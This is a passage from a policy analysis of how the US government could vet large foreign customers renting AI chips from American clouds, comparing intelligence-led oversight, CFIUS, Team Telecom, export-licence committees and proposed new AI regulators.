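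The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will target foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters who compromise American AI technology, and will work with Clayton's group, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A company that rented chips for a foreign intelligence service could easily interest its prosecutors. But the task force can't require providers to verify customers, so it would still depend on whatever records providers chose to keep.

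### The case against intelligence-led oversight

Intelligence agencies have the least power to monitor US companies, the customers a domestic cloud scheme would most need their help to check. American law protects "US persons" from much foreign intelligence surveillance, and the term generally includes companies incorporated in the United States. The NSA can therefore monitor a parent company in Shenzhen fairly freely, but not its Delaware subsidiary. The FBI can ask a court for permission to monitor the subsidiary, but it needs evidence that the subsidiary is working for a foreign power, which a front company with genuine papers is designed to hide.

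Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. Suppose 20 of a provider's 100,000 foreign customers are fronts, and an intelligence check catches all 20 but wrongly flags one honest customer in a thousand. The check would flag about 100 honest customers, five times the number of fronts, and each would need a way to clear its name.

A company on a public list can at least see that it was listed. Commerce listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, on the same day as Megaspeed. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and promised to use every legal avenue against it, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A customer that loses its account because of a secret letter may see only a refusal, with no sign of the reason. A scheme could let a judge with access to the secret evidence review these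 refusals, but the customer would have to know there was something to review.

An intelligence agency that is learning a lot from watching a suspicious Chinese company's account may also want to keep the account open, while an export control agency would want to stop the company from using the chips. Either choice can be right, but the intelligence agency shouldn't be the only one making it.

#### Foreign customers and section 702

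Foreign customers already have a reason to distrust American clouds. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A court approves the general rules once a year but does not approve each target. There were almost 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down a data-transfer agreement with the United States partly because of surveillance under Section 702.

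US intelligence agencies select their targets by phone number or email address, and a customer verification file would contain both. Even if the lead agency promised never to share its files, a German company could reasonably suspect that answering the sign-up questions would help those agencies spy on it. The suspicion would be stronger if the director of national intelligence ran the scheme.

Congress broadened section 702 when it renewed the law in April 2024. It already covered cloud providers, but the new definition added other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The change followed a court ruling that the old definition did not cover one company, which The New York Times reported ran a data centre. A business that only houses another company's servers may therefore also have to help.

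The authority has since lapsed. Congress passed two short extensions in April 2026, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), but the House rejected another in June by 218 votes to 198. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), the lapse on 12 June covered all of the act's Title VII, including powers to target Americans abroad, but not the traditional court orders against individual targets.

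Collection continues because the court approved new rules in March, before the law lapsed, and they remain valid for a year. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that they expire on 17 March 2027. Some phone companies had warned they might stop collecting data if the law lapsed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). But providers still have a legal duty to comply in the meantime.

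Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters want to revive section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives in January. Congress had not settled the question by 18 November. The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. A warrant requirement would protect only Americans, so foreign cloud customers would gain nothing from it.

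## CFIUS and Team Telecom as models for reviewing large foreign customers

A committee can let agencies that hold intelligence about a cloud customer decide jointly with agencies that can order a provider to refuse that customer. The federal government already has three such committee systems, which review foreign investments, telecommunications licences and export licences.

To compare them, suppose a robotics company in Abu Dhabi, controlled by a state investment fund, wants to rent 20,000 H100s in Ohio for a year. At two dollars per chip-hour, the rental would cost about $350 million. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, they would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations over the year and pass the 10^26 reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked order after 146 days. None of the three systems covers a rental like this, so suppose also that Congress has extended them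 to cover it.

### CFIUS

The Treasury Secretary chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which dates from 1975. The Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security also vote, as do the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, along with some smaller investments and property deals. It can usually review a foreign company's purchase of a data centre business, but it cannot review a deal that only rents the chips inside.

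CFIUS requires companies to report some deals that involve critical technology or a foreign government, but most filing is voluntary. Companies file voluntarily because CFIUS rarely reopens a deal it has cleared, and because any of its members can start a review of an unreported deal.

The Abu Dhabi company and its cloud provider would first send CFIUS a draft notice describing the deal and the company's owners. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, officials took about five business days on average to comment on a draft, and three or four more to accept the finished version.

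A 45-day review would then begin. The director of national intelligence would have 30 days to assess the threat, meaning whether the fund is able and likely to harm the United States, for example by passing computing power to Chinese companies. The director would not vote or take part in the policy decision. The voting members would consider what someone could do with 20,000 chips and how much damage that could cause.

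Deals that give a foreign government control normally go on to an investigation of up to 45 more days. CFIUS can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and the president has 15 days to decide on any deal that CFIUS refers to him, so the whole process can take up to 120 days. In 2025 the median case that needed an investigation took 91 days.

The president prohibited only two of the deals filed in 2025. CFIUS can also clear a risky deal with conditions, set out in a mitigation agreement. For the Ohio chips, it might require the company to name everyone who logs in, get permission before re-renting any capacity and pay for an outside auditor. Companies that need more time to negotiate can withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the timeline. They refiled 51 of the 207 full notices from 2025. A second round could take the Ohio case past six months.

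If the members of CFIUS can't agree, the president decides. Japan's Nippon Steel announced in December 2023 that it would buy US Steel. CFIUS couldn't reach a consensus, and President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump then ordered a new review and approved the deal with conditions in June, 18 months after the announcement.

### Team Telecom

Companies need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry calls between the United States and other countries. Team Telecom advises the FCC on whether foreign-owned applicants are a security risk. In April 2020, President Trump made the attorney general its chair through Executive Order 13913. The Department of Justice's *Team Telecom* page lists Defense and Homeland Security as the only other members. Treasury, Commerce, State and several other bodies are advisers.

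The director of national intelligence assesses the threat from every applicant, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Issues Executive Order Formalizing Team Telecom and Executive Branch Review*. Team Telecom can then advise the FCC to grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it. It can also re-examine existing licences. The FCC makes the final decision in each case.

Commerce could take the FCC's role for the Ohio chips. The Justice Department would send the company a list of questions, and Team Telecom's 120-day initial review would begin only once the attorney general considered the answers complete. Team Telecom could then take another 90 days for a closer look. If the company started using the chips on the first of those 210 days, it would pass the 10^26 threshold about two months before Team Telecom had to give its advice.

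These limits still improve on the old system, which had none. Skadden's *Executive Order Seeks to Modernize* (2020) notes that China Mobile applied for a licence in 2011 and the FCC refused it in 2019. Even ordinary reviews could take nine months or much longer. Kelley Drye's *President Formalizes Executive Agency Review of FCC Applications and Licenses* says that neither the applicant nor the FCC could tell whether anyone was still working on the case. But the law firm HWG (2020) warned that the new deadlines contained "significant discretion and loopholes".

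### Appeals over export licences

Commerce already shares decisions about export licences with Defense, State and Energy under a 1995 executive order. Commerce has nine days to send them an application, and they have 30 days to respond. If a department misses that deadline, Commerce can treat it as having no objection.

Suppose Defense wants to refuse the Abu Dhabi company and Commerce wants to approve it. Officials from all four departments discuss the dispute in the Operating Committee, but the chair, who comes from Commerce, normally decides alone within 14 days. Defense then has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which has 11 days to decide by majority vote. If Defense loses again, it has five days to appeal to a cabinet-level board, which also has 11 days. The whole licensing process can take 85 days, and the loser can still appeal to the president. These limits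 exclude time Commerce spends waiting for information from the applicant, so real cases can take longer.

| | CFIUS | Team Telecom | Export licences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chair | Treasury | Attorney general | Commerce |
| If members disagree | The president decides | Majority vote | Commerce decides, and the others can appeal |
| Time limit | 120 days, including the president's 15 | 210 days, before the FCC decides | 85 days, before any appeal to the president |
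| Final decision | CFIUS clears the deal or the president blocks it | FCC | Commerce, unless a department appeals |

### The pace of a cloud contract

Even CFIUS's short procedure, a 30-day assessment of a simplified filing, would be far too slow for most cloud customers, who can rent a single server in a few minutes. It would also seriously hinder a start-up that needs 1,000 chips next week.

A $350 million contract, by contrast, may take months to negotiate, and the provider may have to install the chips before the customer can use them. If the parties file early, a 90-day review could run alongside this work without adding any delay. A 210-day review would probably cause delays, and the customer might rent chips in another country instead.

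Cloud rentals are also easier to reverse than the deals CFIUS was designed to review. Undoing a merger is expensive, so it makes sense to review it before it closes, but a provider can cut off a customer in an afternoon. The committee could therefore let the company start with 2,000 chips while the review was under way. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, too few to train a leading model but enough to fine-tune one, so the committee might not want to offer this option to a customer it already suspected.

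Government funding lapses can also hold up reviews. CFIUS paused its deadlines for a total of more than 120 days because of three lapses between October 2025 and April 2026. The longest lasted about eleven weeks and affected only parts of Homeland Security. A lapse at any one of the committee's nine bodies can interrupt its work, while an agency working alone would be affected only by lapses in its own funding.

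### How many customers a committee could review

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, including 207 full notices and 140 short declarations. Amazon alone claims to have millions of cloud customers. Reviewing one million of them at CFIUS's pace would take almost 2,900 years.

A committee could therefore review only the very largest customers, and its caseload would depend on where the government set the threshold. Nobody publishes a count of foreign customers by size, so any estimate needs some guesses. Assume that:

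- 20 foreign customers rent at least 20,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in American data centres
- halving the threshold doubles the number of customers above it, which is roughly how company sizes are distributed
- each customer needs 1.5 reviews a year, because customers sign new contracts and expand old ones.

The number of reviews is then 1.5 × 20 × 20,000, or 600,000, divided by the threshold in chips.

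| Threshold in H100s | Foreign customers above it | Reviews a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 20 | 30 |
| 5,000 | 80 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

On these assumptions, a committee with CFIUS's caseload could set its threshold at about 1,700 chips. If 100 foreign customers had 20,000 chips, rather than 20 customers, the threshold would have to be about 8,600 chips. The right threshold could easily lie outside this range, but it is very unlikely to be as low as 100 chips.

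The threshold would also have to rise over time. If customers doubled the computing power they rented and the threshold stayed the same, the caseload would double too. The government could slow this growth by vetting regular customers in advance. CFIUS is piloting this approach with frequent investors, and an official expects to introduce the full version in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

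A threshold of 1,700 chips would miss the Delaware company with a hidden parent in Shenzhen, because the company wants only 1,000. Even with a lower threshold, the committee would have no reason to ask about the company, because it would look American.

CFIUS has to find deals that nobody reports to it. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, looked into 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. It found them partly through news reports and commercial databases, which rarely cover cloud contracts. A committee reviewing large foreign cloud customers would need providers to verify their customers and report the large ones, so it would depend on a verification scheme run by someone else.

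### What happens after approval

Team Telecom's record on Chinese phone companies is poor. In June 2020, a bipartisan Senate investigation found that the government had "little-to-no oversight" of Chinese state-owned carriers for nearly twenty years, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Senate investigators find ‘national security risks’ posed by Chinese telecoms*. The investigators blamed an informal process, too few resources and a lack of statutory authority, according to CyberScoop's *Shoddy US government review of Chinese telcos endangered national security*. A 2020 executive order made the process formal, but Team Telecom still depends on that order, so a future president could abolish it.

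Taking away a company's licence may not remove it from American networks either. The FCC had denied or revoked the licences of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom by 2022. Yet *Stranger Pings* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on China, found that all three still had large unregulated operations in the United States. According to The Record, the FCC's decisions didn't force them to remove their equipment or stop doing business with other technology companies. One proposed remedy would extend Team Telecom's powers to private commercial arrangements. A cloud committee would need similar powers, or a customer it refused could get access through a subsidiary or reseller.

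CFIUS has a firmer legal basis and more staff, but it also has trouble monitoring its mitigation agreements. The number of active agreements roughly quadrupled in the decade to 2022, according to GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024). In 2018, GAO warned that staff shortages may have limited monitoring. The agencies later hired more people, and the Defense Department now aims to give each officer about 15 agreements.

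Cloud agreements would be easier to staff in one respect, because a condition on a one-year rental could expire with the rental, while CFIUS's agreements generally have no end date and so accumulate. If a quarter of 350 reviews a year led to conditions, the committee would have about 88 agreements to monitor, which would require six officers if each had the same caseload as the Defense Department's officers. But a cloud customer can change how it uses its chips overnight, so each agreement might need more attention than one covering a factory.

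CFIUS's current pace of inspections would be too slow for cloud rentals. At the end of 2025 it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its agencies had made 40 site visits during the year. At that rate, each agreement or condition would get a visit about once every six years, so most one-year rentals would end before an inspection.

CFIUS has been moving further away from this kind of work. National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report* shows that site visits fell by about half from 2024. The share of notices that ended in a mitigation agreement fell from 23 percent in 2022 to about 7 percent in 2025, in line with the administration's aim of relying less on such agreements. CFIUS disclosed no civil penalties for 2025, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, compared with five imposed in 2024, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

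Visits fell much more steeply than the number of active agreements, which only went from 242 to 234. Fewer agreements could mean that CFIUS is dropping conditions that achieved little, which would free its staff for serious cases, but the decrease seems too small to explain the fall in visits.

### Shared expertise and shared vetoes

A committee's main advantage is the range of people it can draw on. Officials told GAO that they often bring their own specialists on site visits, such as Navy engineers, Army chemists and Energy Department physicists. In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to investigate foreign investments. A cloud committee could similarly have BIS investigate the Abu Dhabi company's owners and CAISI work out what the 20,000 chips could do, and all its members could read the intelligence agencies' assessment.

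The company would also get one answer, because the agencies would settle their disagreements in the committee before instructing the provider. But a company that CFIUS clears may still need an export licence from Commerce.

The same arrangement makes it hard to fine companies. Treasury and the other agencies assigned to an agreement can order a company to fix a problem, but every CFIUS member must agree before the committee can impose a fine. Officials told GAO that reaching consensus was difficult, strained their resources and delayed enforcement. GAO recommended a written procedure for these decisions. Treasury had drafted one by April 2025, but GAO reported that it still needed the other members' consent. Under the same rule, a cloud provider could work out which department was most likely to object to a fine and seek its support.

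CFIUS does at least assign responsibility for individual companies. Since 2019, the Treasury has monitored every new agreement jointly with at least one other agency that knows the subject. This helps with routine problems, but when nine bodies spend months discussing a fine, Congress still can't tell which of them to hold accountable.

Majority voting would prevent some deadlock. HWG thought Team Telecom's voting rules would reduce the risk of stalled reviews but make recommendations to block or revoke licences more likely. It also expected the attorney general's leadership and the small role of the economic departments to favour restrictions over investment. The choice of members therefore matters as much as the voting rule. A cloud committee of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security would probably refuse customers that one led by Commerce would accept.

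The export licence system has the best decision rule of the three. One department is responsible for the decision, the others must object by a deadline, and a department that strongly disagrees can appeal without blocking every other case. Its weakness is that Commerce controls the process until another department appeals, and the Megaspeed dispute suggests how long Commerce can delay a decision. For cloud customers, the other departments would need the right to start a case themselves, as any CFIUS member already can.

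## Proposals for a new federal AI regulator

Congress could also have a new AI regulator oversee customer verification. Since 2023, members of Congress, companies and campaign groups have proposed about ten such regulators, ranging from a small office in Commerce to a cabinet department. Most would regulate only companies that develop AI models. A few would also cover companies that rent out chips, but these proposals differ on which customers those companies should check.

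### From a framework to a bill

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight to stop advanced AI from helping people build biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), archived by AGORA, would require companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI to report large purchases or heavy use to an oversight body and to ensure that customers were "known and vetted, particularly with respect to foreign persons". The word "particularly" implies that companies would vet American customers too.

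The senators suggested borrowing the size threshold from President Biden's 2023 order. That order set one threshold at 10^26 operations for a training run and another at 10^20 operations a second for a cluster's capacity. The Delaware company's 1,000 H100s would have fallen far short of both, so its provider would have had nothing to report.

The framework listed four options for the oversight body: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency and a committee modelled on CFIUS. The senators liked the Energy Department's supercomputing expertise and its experience with classified information. The department also has its own intelligence office, but little experience supervising cloud companies.

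By December they had chosen the Commerce Department. With Senator Maggie Hassan, they introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. Within a year of enactment, the under secretary would have issued binding customer verification standards for chip sellers and infrastructure-as-a-service providers.

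The standards would have applied only to dealings with foreign persons. Providers would have had to record each foreign customer's name, internet address, beneficial owners and the place where the customer would use the service. They would also have had to identify and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security. The bill set no minimum order size, so the standards would have covered a foreign student in Toronto who rented one server.

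The senators' bill would have missed the Delaware company because it treated any company organised under American law as a US person, whoever owned it. Commerce's 2024 draft rule was stricter, because it would have required providers to look for foreign owners first. The senators' framework would also have missed the company, because its order was too small.

Under the bill, a provider that ignored the standards could have owed up to $1 million a day, far more than the $48,000 a day that 1,000 H100s bring in at two dollars per chip-hour. However, the office could not have ordered a provider to refuse a customer, because it could only prohibit the release of AI models. If a provider reported a dangerous foreign customer, the office would have had to ask BIS or the Treasury to find a legal way to stop the rental.

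The staffing plan was better thought out. Eight named agencies, including BIS, CISA and the NSA, would each have lent the office at least one employee for at least a year. The NSA employee would have given Commerce a quicker way to check a customer's name against classified files. The office could also have hired 50 people outside the normal federal pay scale.

The proposed regulator's authorised budget was $50 million. That would pay for about 76 people at FinCEN's 2024 cost per employee, based on FinCEN's budget request. These staff would also have had to review new frontier models within 90 days, and the models would probably have got more of their attention than the cloud customers.

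In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Center for AI Policy welcomed the bill as the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when the congressional term ended.

### Licences for developers and licences for data centres

In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a framework under which an independent oversight body would license and audit companies developing the most capable general-purpose models. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would instead create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers that released a very large model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

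Both plans put the duties on developers, so a cloud provider could rent 100,000 chips to an unlicensed developer without having to tell anyone. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

The Center for AI Policy's model bill, published in 2024, would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration to license risky models and track sales of advanced chips. Chip sales records can show that a data centre in Virginia owns 50,000 H100s, but an official needs the data centre's customer records to find out who is renting them.

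Microsoft came closer to addressing the problem in May 2023, when it proposed that a new agency license both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Data centre operators would have to meet physical security and cybersecurity standards. For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with the customer, whether the developer, the application maker or the cloud provider, would have to know who the customer was. Microsoft did not limit this requirement to foreign customers, so it could have covered the Delaware company, although renting plain computing power might not have counted as a sensitive use.

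Microsoft had an obvious interest in the plan because it already had secure data centres and a large compliance department, while a smaller rival would have had to build both before it could get a licence. But the plan wasn't purely self-serving, since it would also have made Microsoft ask its own customers awkward questions.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a licence for cloud providers and data centres that run above 10^17 operations a second. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and verify their customers. About 100 H100s can reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so almost every serious AI cloud would need a licence.

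This trigger is better than the ones in the Senate proposals because it depends on the provider's size. The Delaware company couldn't avoid the check by splitting its order between three large clouds, and its American registration wouldn't matter. But unless the regulator added a minimum threshold for customers, providers would also have to verify a great many people who pose no risk.

### The proposals of 2026

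The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules for developers, receive their incident reports and license the private organisations that assess them. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. Obernolte and Trahan had earlier drafted the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which has stalled.

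The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no duties for companies that rent out chips. Only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to register. The government would mostly learn about a training run from the developer, which works for OpenAI but not for a group that wants to stay hidden. A report from the cloud provider would be a useful check on what developers disclose.

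*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the new official could also raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. This restriction is strange, since developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a much larger body. Their September bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty" for violators.

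The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, but the summary includes no role for cloud providers in this. That is a large gap, because officials enforcing a pause on training would need to know who was running thousands of chips together. Cloud providers are the most likely to know, since they bill the customers.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed regulating AI companies through federal charters, as the government does with national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a new National AI Charter Authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, while larger ones would need approval from Congress. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a business that only rents out chips would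 need a charter.

Her plan would also stop a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. This could help customer verification, because a developer such as Google would become another company's cloud customer if it had to sell its data centres. But the plan would mean breaking up several of the largest companies in the world, and better cloud records would not be reason enough to do that.

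Other proposals would create new duties without a new regulator. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes one bill that would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems and another that would direct NIST to write guidelines for tracking AI agents and verifying who built them.

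OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. In an earlier policy paper, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, it asked policymakers to create institutions that can learn, experiment and update their standards. Either a new agency or a better-funded CAISI could fit that description.

| Proposal | Body and place in government | Main powers | Companies that rent out chips | Status |
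| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework, 2024 | Four options, including Commerce and a new agency | License frontier models | Vet customers and report very large users | Led to a bill |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Safety review office in Commerce | Block models, fine companies | Verify foreign customers of any size | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal framework, 2023 | Independent oversight body | License and audit developers | No customer checks | Never became law |
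| Hawley and Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Programme in the Energy Department | Test models before release | No customer checks | Not passed |
| Center for AI Policy model bill, 2024 | New agency | License models, track chip sales | Covered as owners of chips | Model text only |
| Microsoft blueprint, 2023 | New agency | License models and data centres | Licensed, with customer checks for sensitive uses | Company proposal |
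| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Under secretary in Commerce | License assessors, suspend risky models | No duties in the sponsors' summary | In House committees |
| Sanders and Casar bill, 2026 | Cabinet department | Ban superintelligence, approve advanced models | No duties in the sponsors' summary | Long odds |
| Jayapal framework, 2026 | National AI Charter Authority | Grant charters, oversee testing | Unclear | Not yet a bill |

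### Is a single mission an advantage?

A new regulator would not promote exports, so its head would have less reason than the Commerce Secretary to put trade talks ahead of a case like Megaspeed's.

Congress has split an agency over conflicting duties before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics argued that it usually put promotion first. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

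The new commission then attracted the opposite complaint, that it made reactors too slow and expensive to build. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. A cloud regulator could also become too cautious, because Congress would hold hearings if it let a Chinese front company through, while most people would never hear about it turning away a hundred honest start-ups.

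The need to pay specialists more is a weaker reason for a new agency. A good AI engineer can earn several times a federal salary, so the regulator would need to pay above the federal scale. But Congress can exempt particular jobs from that scale in any agency, as the 2024 bill would have done within Commerce, and it could do the same for BIS.

A regulator that oversaw only the cloud market would be in real danger of capture by the few large companies that dominate it. It would get much of its information from them, hire from them and lose staff to them. Its rules might gradually come to suit companies with hundreds of lawyers. OpenAI itself warns against locking "today's industry structure into law".

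Existing agencies are also exposed to industry influence, given how closely Commerce has had to deal with Nvidia. But Commerce's export control bureau, BIS, also licenses aircraft parts and chemicals, so it would survive a falling-out with the cloud industry. A regulator funded entirely by that industry's licence fees might worry more about one.

A new regulator could also give providers one more agency to answer to. BIS would still ask about data centres abroad, CISA would still want reports of hacking, and the Treasury would still enforce sanctions. Congress could address this overlap by making one agency's orders final when two disagree about a cloud customer. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar for frontier models, by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal body to restrict one because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

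A new regulator would have to take power from other agencies to oversee customer verification, and the congressional committees that oversee those agencies would object. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. A bill that also gave the regulator authority over parts of export control and banking law would probably need the cooperation of the Foreign Affairs and Financial Services committees.

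### How long the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a good example of how quickly a new regulator can start work. Congress created it on 21 July 2010, after the financial crisis, and gave it consumer protection duties that seven agencies had shared. It officially opened a year later. It had about 750 employees by the end of 2011, nearly 1,000 by the autumn of 2012 and more than 1,300 by the autumn of 2013.

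The bureau announced its first penalty in July 2012, two years after the law passed. Capital One agreed to pay it $25 million and refund about $140 million to customers. The bureau's main mortgage lending rule took effect in January 2014, three and a half years after the law passed.

A fight over the bureau's director caused some of the delay. Republican senators blocked President Obama's nominee in 2011, and without a director the bureau couldn't use its new powers over lenders that weren't banks, such as payday lenders. Obama appointed him during a disputed Senate recess in January 2012, but the Senate didn't confirm him until July 2013.

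The CFPB had advantages that a cloud regulator would lack. It inherited staff and a large body of consumer law from older regulators, and the Federal Reserve funded it, so it didn't need Congress to approve its budget every year. A cloud regulator would have to recruit scarce engineers and write most of its rules from scratch. But it could be much smaller, since it would oversee hundreds of providers, while the CFPB oversees much of American consumer lending.

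Two or three years from law to first penalty therefore seems a reasonable guess, and five wouldn't be surprising. The 2024 bill set a much faster schedule. Commerce would have had 180 days to set up the office, and the verification standards would have been due a year after the bill became law. An office that opened on its deadline would have had about six months to write them.

A missed deadline can also weaken a regulator's powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could go ahead if it didn't finish in time. The requirement would then be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines. A cloud scheme with automatic approvals would have the same weakness in its first years, when the regulator would be short of staff and customers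 would know it.

Still, a new agency can start slowly and finish a major rule sooner than existing agencies do, which makes the slow start a weaker objection. The CFPB put its main mortgage rule into force faster than Commerce has moved on its cloud rule or CISA on its incident-reporting rule. The CFPB had a clear statute, its own funding and no earlier mission to fall back on when the new work became difficult.

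### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

Supporters of a new regulator often want it to be independent of the president. For most of the past century, Congress could try to achieve this by putting a commission in charge and letting the president dismiss its members only for serious failings. The Supreme Court allowed this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss the officials who use it. It also reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

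The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Court added that any agency that "executes" instructions from Congress "against private parties" exercises executive power. A regulator that required Amazon to verify its customers, and fined it for failing to, would almost certainly be exercising that power. Congress could still call the body that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023 independent, but the president could fire its leaders for any reason.

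Three justices dissented, arguing that the history was much less clear than the majority claimed, and asked why the Federal Reserve should be different. On the same day, the Court had upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because the Federal Reserve has a "distinct historical tradition", which a regulator founded in 2027 would lack.

Putting the new regulator inside the Federal Reserve, even with separate funding, also wouldn't protect it from a president who wanted it to do less. The CFPB has separate funding and is formally part of the Federal Reserve System, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could fire its director, according to Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials*. President Trump did so in February 2025. The new acting head told staff to stop nearly all their work, and in April the bureau tried to dismiss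 about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, until a court intervened.

Congress's remaining tools are weaker. It can require Senate confirmation, as the 2024 bill did. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary choose the new under secretary without Senate confirmation. The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorum rules, which prevent a commission from acting with too few members, and supermajority votes, which would require support from a member of the minority party. It warns that both could make an agency slow or unable to act.

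These tools would need careful use in a cloud scheme, where inaction is often dangerous. If the agency needed four of five commissioners to agree before refusing a customer, two could block it from refusing a front company. It would make more sense to write the verification duty into the statute and require four votes to waive it. Providers would then still have to check their customers even if a president fired the commissioners. But no voting rule can stop a president from telling the agency not to fine anyone.

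*Slaughter* removes much of the difference between a new agency and an existing one. The new agency's head might be free of the Commerce Secretary's trade concerns but not of the president's. A new agency would therefore probably have made little difference in the Megaspeed case.

### What the next Congress plans

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

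Democratic leaders in Congress have talked mostly about AI developers. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The new Congress will probably begin with hearings and demands for documents. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue.

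Those hearings could be useful even without a new law. A committee could ask cloud providers how many foreign customers rent more than 1,000 chips, a number that any verification scheme would need.

According to Newsroom America, Shakeel Hashim of Transformer predicts that Congress will pass a bill on frontier models in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. The National Law Review, however, expects many proposals to fail before the 2028 election. Democrats disagree among themselves about licences, charters and liability, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump's June 2026 order on AI disclaimed any mandatory licensing, which suggests that he would veto a bill to create a licensing agency. Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) notes that overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

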